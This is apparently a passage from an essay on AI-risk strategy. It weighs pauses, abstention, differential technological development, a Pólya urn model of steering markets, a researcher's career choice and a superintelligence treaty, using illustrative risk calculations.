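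The danger has two parts. *State hazard* is the danger of having a system of a given ability in use, and it adds up month by month. *Step hazard* is the danger of moving to a stronger system. If safety research achieves nothing, a year's pause at the start still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because people spend the year with a fairly harmless system and then pass through the dangerous stages quickly. Under the same assumption, a year's pause that begins after about month 13 raises the chance, because people spend the year with a dangerous system.

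So in this model the later jump is helpful. But the model assumes that a given step is equally dangerous however fast a developer takes it, and Gan notes that an early pause could add risk if haste made each step more dangerous. Haste probably would, since people need time to notice that something has gone wrong. The overhang is therefore a good reason to restrict the build-up of chips during a pause and to lift the pause gradually, but a weaker reason not to pause, especially if safety research does achieve something.

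### When to abstain

*Differential technological development* quotes Bostrom's account of the reasoning that makes abstaining look foolish. In it, a technology brings a small benefit to whoever builds it and does a larger harm to everybody. If someone else is going to build it anyway, abstaining won't prevent the harm, so one might as well collect the benefit. Bostrom parodies this reasoning with a scientist who announces that a device will soon destroy the world and adds, "Fortunately, we got the grant to build it!"

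The reasoning is valid if H is unaffected, but even a small chance of being wrong about that can reverse the conclusion. With B at 1 and H at 1,000, taking part does more harm than good if there is more than a 0.1 per cent chance that nobody else would have built the device. Bostrom also notices that scientists use the argument selectively. They argue that cutting their funding is futile because researchers abroad will do the work anyway, but they hardly ever use the same argument to ask for a cut.

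Abstaining is right in two situations. The first is when a person's contribution is harmful and others won't fully or promptly replace it, which is more likely for a rare specialist or a chip supplier than for an ordinary engineer. The second is when a duty forbids the work, regardless of who else would do it. Drago thinks people remain responsible for what they build whatever their incentives, and he compares blaming the incentives to saying that one was only following orders.

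Outside these situations, abstaining may just give up influence. Suppose a government asks an engineer to help write safety tests for frontier models, and she refuses because she disapproves of superintelligence. Her refusal won't change when superintelligence arrives, and people who care less will write the tests. Unless she thinks helping would itself be wrong, she should accept. Kingsnorth's kind of refusal doesn't aim at influence, so this loss doesn't count against it.

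A company can also abstain for a while. Bostrom describes a leading developer "burning" some of its lead by stopping for extra safety work while it is still ahead. This needs no treaty or regulator, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He considers it relatively attractive, but a lead of a few months gives little time for that work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that when one of three developers slows to the pace that is best for all three together, the other two slow only part of the way to that pace.

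### Changing the order of inventions

Someone who accepts that every possible technology will arrive can still try to affect which arrives first. Bostrom calls this *differential technological development*, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He points out that this strategy is compatible with believing that technology can't be stopped, because a technology's effects also depend on when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances.

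Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds an early example in ancient China, where followers of the philosopher Mo Zi spread knowledge of how to defend cities in order to make attacking them impractical. He also imagines a history in which people invented vaccines before they began crossing oceans. Neither technology had to come first, and this order might have spared the Americas their great epidemics.

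He divides protective technologies by how they work:

- A *safety technology* modifies the dangerous one, as when engineers put coded locks on nuclear weapons.
- A *defensive technology* leaves it alone but limits the damage, as a vaccine does against an engineered virus.
- A *substitute* provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar panels do for coal.

The strategy works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can change its timing. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024) concludes that both are sometimes possible. But foresight is often poor. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers used it to design a stealth bomber.

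Sandberg thinks the strategy is most promising when the protective technology acts directly on the problem, people can agree on whether it works, and it improves something that already exists. Timing is easiest to change in a neglected field, where a little money has a large effect. He also points out that if many people could release a dangerous invention, one person's bad judgement is enough for it to happen, which is why bans are unreliable. Protective projects are hard to stop for the same reason, since one funder's good judgement is enough to start one even if every other funder turns it down.

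Renewable energy is the standard example of successful steering. People were going to use more electricity in any case, but it didn't have to come from coal. Drago describes how governments and investors paid for solar and wind power for years before either could compete. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped has doubled. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, therefore bring the price down to about 11 per cent of its starting level (0.8¹⁰). Subsidies helped bring about the early doublings by paying for modules that ordinary customers wouldn't have bought.

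Solar power meets Sandberg's conditions unusually well. Panels directly replace coal, their output is easy to measure, and the basic cell already existed. AI is a harder case. Sandberg warns that the strategy works less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are difficult to predict, and there is no comparable way to measure how safe a model is. Safety research can also make models more useful, and so speed up the AI development it was meant to make safe. AI policy also may not have decades to work, as climate policy did.

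Drago wants a similar effort for AI that helps workers instead of replacing them, such as models that each serve one person and learn from that person's knowledge. He thinks the chance to build it won't last, because ordinary people can pay for such tools only while they have wages. His company makes these tools, so he has an interest in saying this, but the reasoning is sound, because people who have already lost their incomes can't be the customers who bring the price down.

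### An urn with two colours

The mathematician George Pólya studied a process that shows why early effort can matter so much. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. The share of red balls is certain to approach some fixed value, but that value is random and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

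Suppose red balls represent AI that helps workers, blue balls represent AI that replaces them, and each draw represents a customer copying an earlier one. Adding one red ball before the first draw, when the urn holds one of each colour, raises the expected final share of red from 1/2 to 2/3 and the chance that red ends up in the majority from 50 to 75 per cent. Adding it when the urn holds 50 of each raises the expected share only to 51/101, or about 0.505, and the chance of a majority to 54 per cent. The early ball raises the expected share more than thirty times as much as the late one.

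An observer who had watched many such urns could correctly say that the shares always settle, but someone could still influence where they settle.

Barnett and colleagues would object that the colours aren't equally competitive. They think there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, so firms that use AI to help workers will lose to firms that use it to replace them, whichever kind of AI was built first. The urn can represent this if each blue ball is more likely to be drawn than each red one. Red's share then eventually shrinks towards zero, however many red balls the urn held at the start.

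Competition can take a long time to erase early choices if one option is only slightly better. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour and a blue ball is 10 per cent more likely to be drawn than a red one, red balls still typically make up about 30 per cent of the urn after a million draws. If a blue ball is twice as likely to be drawn, red balls typically make up less than 1 per cent. Barnett and colleagues' example of a thousand robots cleaning a thousand rooms suggests that robots have a large advantage in cleaning. The advantage may be smaller in teaching or nursing, where many customers may want a person.

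Solar power also shows that one option's advantage over another isn't always fixed. In 1980 coal would have beaten solar in almost any fair contest, but each early sale of solar panels made the next one cheaper. A law can change the advantage too, for example by taxing machines and wages equally. Someone who wants to steer a competitive market should therefore look for measures that keep changing customers' choices, because the effect of a single early push will fade if the other option stays better.

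### Which response fits which claim

| What is certain | The outcome is good in almost any form | The outcome is bad in almost any form | Its value depends on its form |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will come one day, whatever anyone does | Hasten, if the speed passes the break-even | Delay it and prepare for it | Steer, and start early |
| It will come if some condition holds | Protect the condition, and hasten if the speed passes the break-even | Try to remove the condition, for example by treaty | Steer, and use the condition to bargain for a better form |
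| No single participant can prevent it | Join if others wouldn't do the work as well or as soon | Abstain if others won't fill the gap, and organise joint action | Work wherever one has most influence over the form |
| It will come by a stated year | Hasten only if there is useful time to save | Delay it within the deadline and prepare | Finish first whatever has to exist before it arrives |

A duty or a heavy burden on the person acting can rule out any of these. The last column seems the most relevant to superintelligence, because even Bostrom's case for hastening it depends on it taking a form that cures people instead of killing them.

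### A researcher with a job offer

One of five frontier developers offers a researcher a job improving its models. She believes she can't prevent superintelligence. On the earlier figures, her work would bring it forward by a little over three hours. With T at 1 and G at 1,000, that speed-up is worth as much as a 0.4-in-a-million increase in the chance that superintelligence takes a good form.

She thinks each year of extra speed lowers the chance of a good form by 0.5 percentage points, five times the break-even. She could also ask to do safety research at the same company, which she guesses would raise that chance by 2 in a million. Or she could work on defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks for a nonprofit, which might raise it by 1 in a million. The next candidate would achieve half of what she would at the company, but only a fifth at the nonprofit, because it struggles to recruit.

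| Option | Value of the earlier date | Effect on the form | Total after allowing for her replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the models | +0.4 | −1.9 | −0.7 |
| Safety research at the company | 0 | +2 | +1.0 |
| Cyber defence at the nonprofit | 0 | +1 | +0.8 |
| Decline and do unrelated work | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the values are in millionths of G. She should turn down the job she was offered and ask for the safety research job instead. If the company's next-best applicant for the safety job would achieve 80 per cent as much as she would, the value of her taking it falls to 0.4 and the nonprofit is better.

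Her moral view matters even more than the hiring market. If she counts only people alive today and uses Bostrom's death rate, a year sooner is worth 2.4 percentage points instead of 0.1. Improving the models then comes out at about +3.5, the best of the four options. With the actual death rate, it comes out at about +0.4, and safety research is again the best option. So two careful people who agree about AI could still make opposite choices.

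These guesses are rough, but she can improve the most important one before she signs by asking whether safety researchers at the company can delay a release or publish bad results. If they can do neither, her 2 in a million is too high. And if she believes that building superintelligence at the present risk wrongs the people who never agreed to it, she should rule out the job improving the models even if it comes out best in the table. She would then have to ask whether safety research at the company also counts as taking part.

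### A government weighing a treaty

A government is considering a treaty with its main rival that would delay superintelligence by two years. Its advisers say superintelligence is coming either way. They put the chance that it takes a bad form at 30 per cent without the treaty, 20 per cent if the treaty holds, and 40 per cent if the rival cheats and builds it first.

With T at 1 and G at 1,000, two years of delay are as bad as an extra 0.2 percentage points of risk. Let *q* be the chance that the treaty holds. Signing is better if 20.2*q* + 40(1 − *q*) is below 30, so *q* has to be above about 51 per cent. If the government counts only people alive today and uses Bostrom's death rate, two years of delay are as bad as nearly 5 extra points of risk, and *q* has to be above 66 per cent.

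Inspection changes this more than moral philosophy does. If inspectors caught cheating early enough to keep the risk at 32 per cent instead of 40, the first threshold would fall from 51 per cent to 17. In a trust dilemma, inspection also makes the rival less nervous, which should raise *q* itself.

The treaty has to limit the speed of development. In Gan's model of three racing developers, the dangerous period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing each developer uses to make its models more capable stretches the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4 per cent. Requiring each developer to use a quarter of its computing for safety, while letting them race, cuts it only to about 54 per cent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Nvidia and five AI developers including OpenAI and Anthropic signed on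 29 September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race.

The inputs to this model are judgements, so nobody should treat 4 per cent as a forecast. The comparison between policies is more useful, but it too depends on safety research being productive. If the research achieves nothing, a limit that stretches the period to 30 months raises the risk by about 5 points, because people spend longer with dangerous systems. A treaty should therefore specify what developers do with the computing they no longer use to advance their models. In ten versions of Gan's model, a pause that moves this computing into safety research lowers the risk by between 21 and 68 points. The effect of making developers do their research with older models ranges from a 12-point rise in risk to a 36-point fall.

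Bostrom worries that an international ban could become permanent, because no country could continue development outside it, and that enforcing it could require something close to a world police state. He is more open to a short agreement in which America and China suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle. A fixed period makes a permanent ban less likely but increases the risk of a sudden jump when it ends, so the two governments should also agree on how quickly training may resume.

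The government could instead pause on its own. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. That might leave time for some urgent testing, but a treaty could provide more. If *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* is right that China doesn't yet appear determined to win an AI race, the government should offer a treaty now, before China commits to one.
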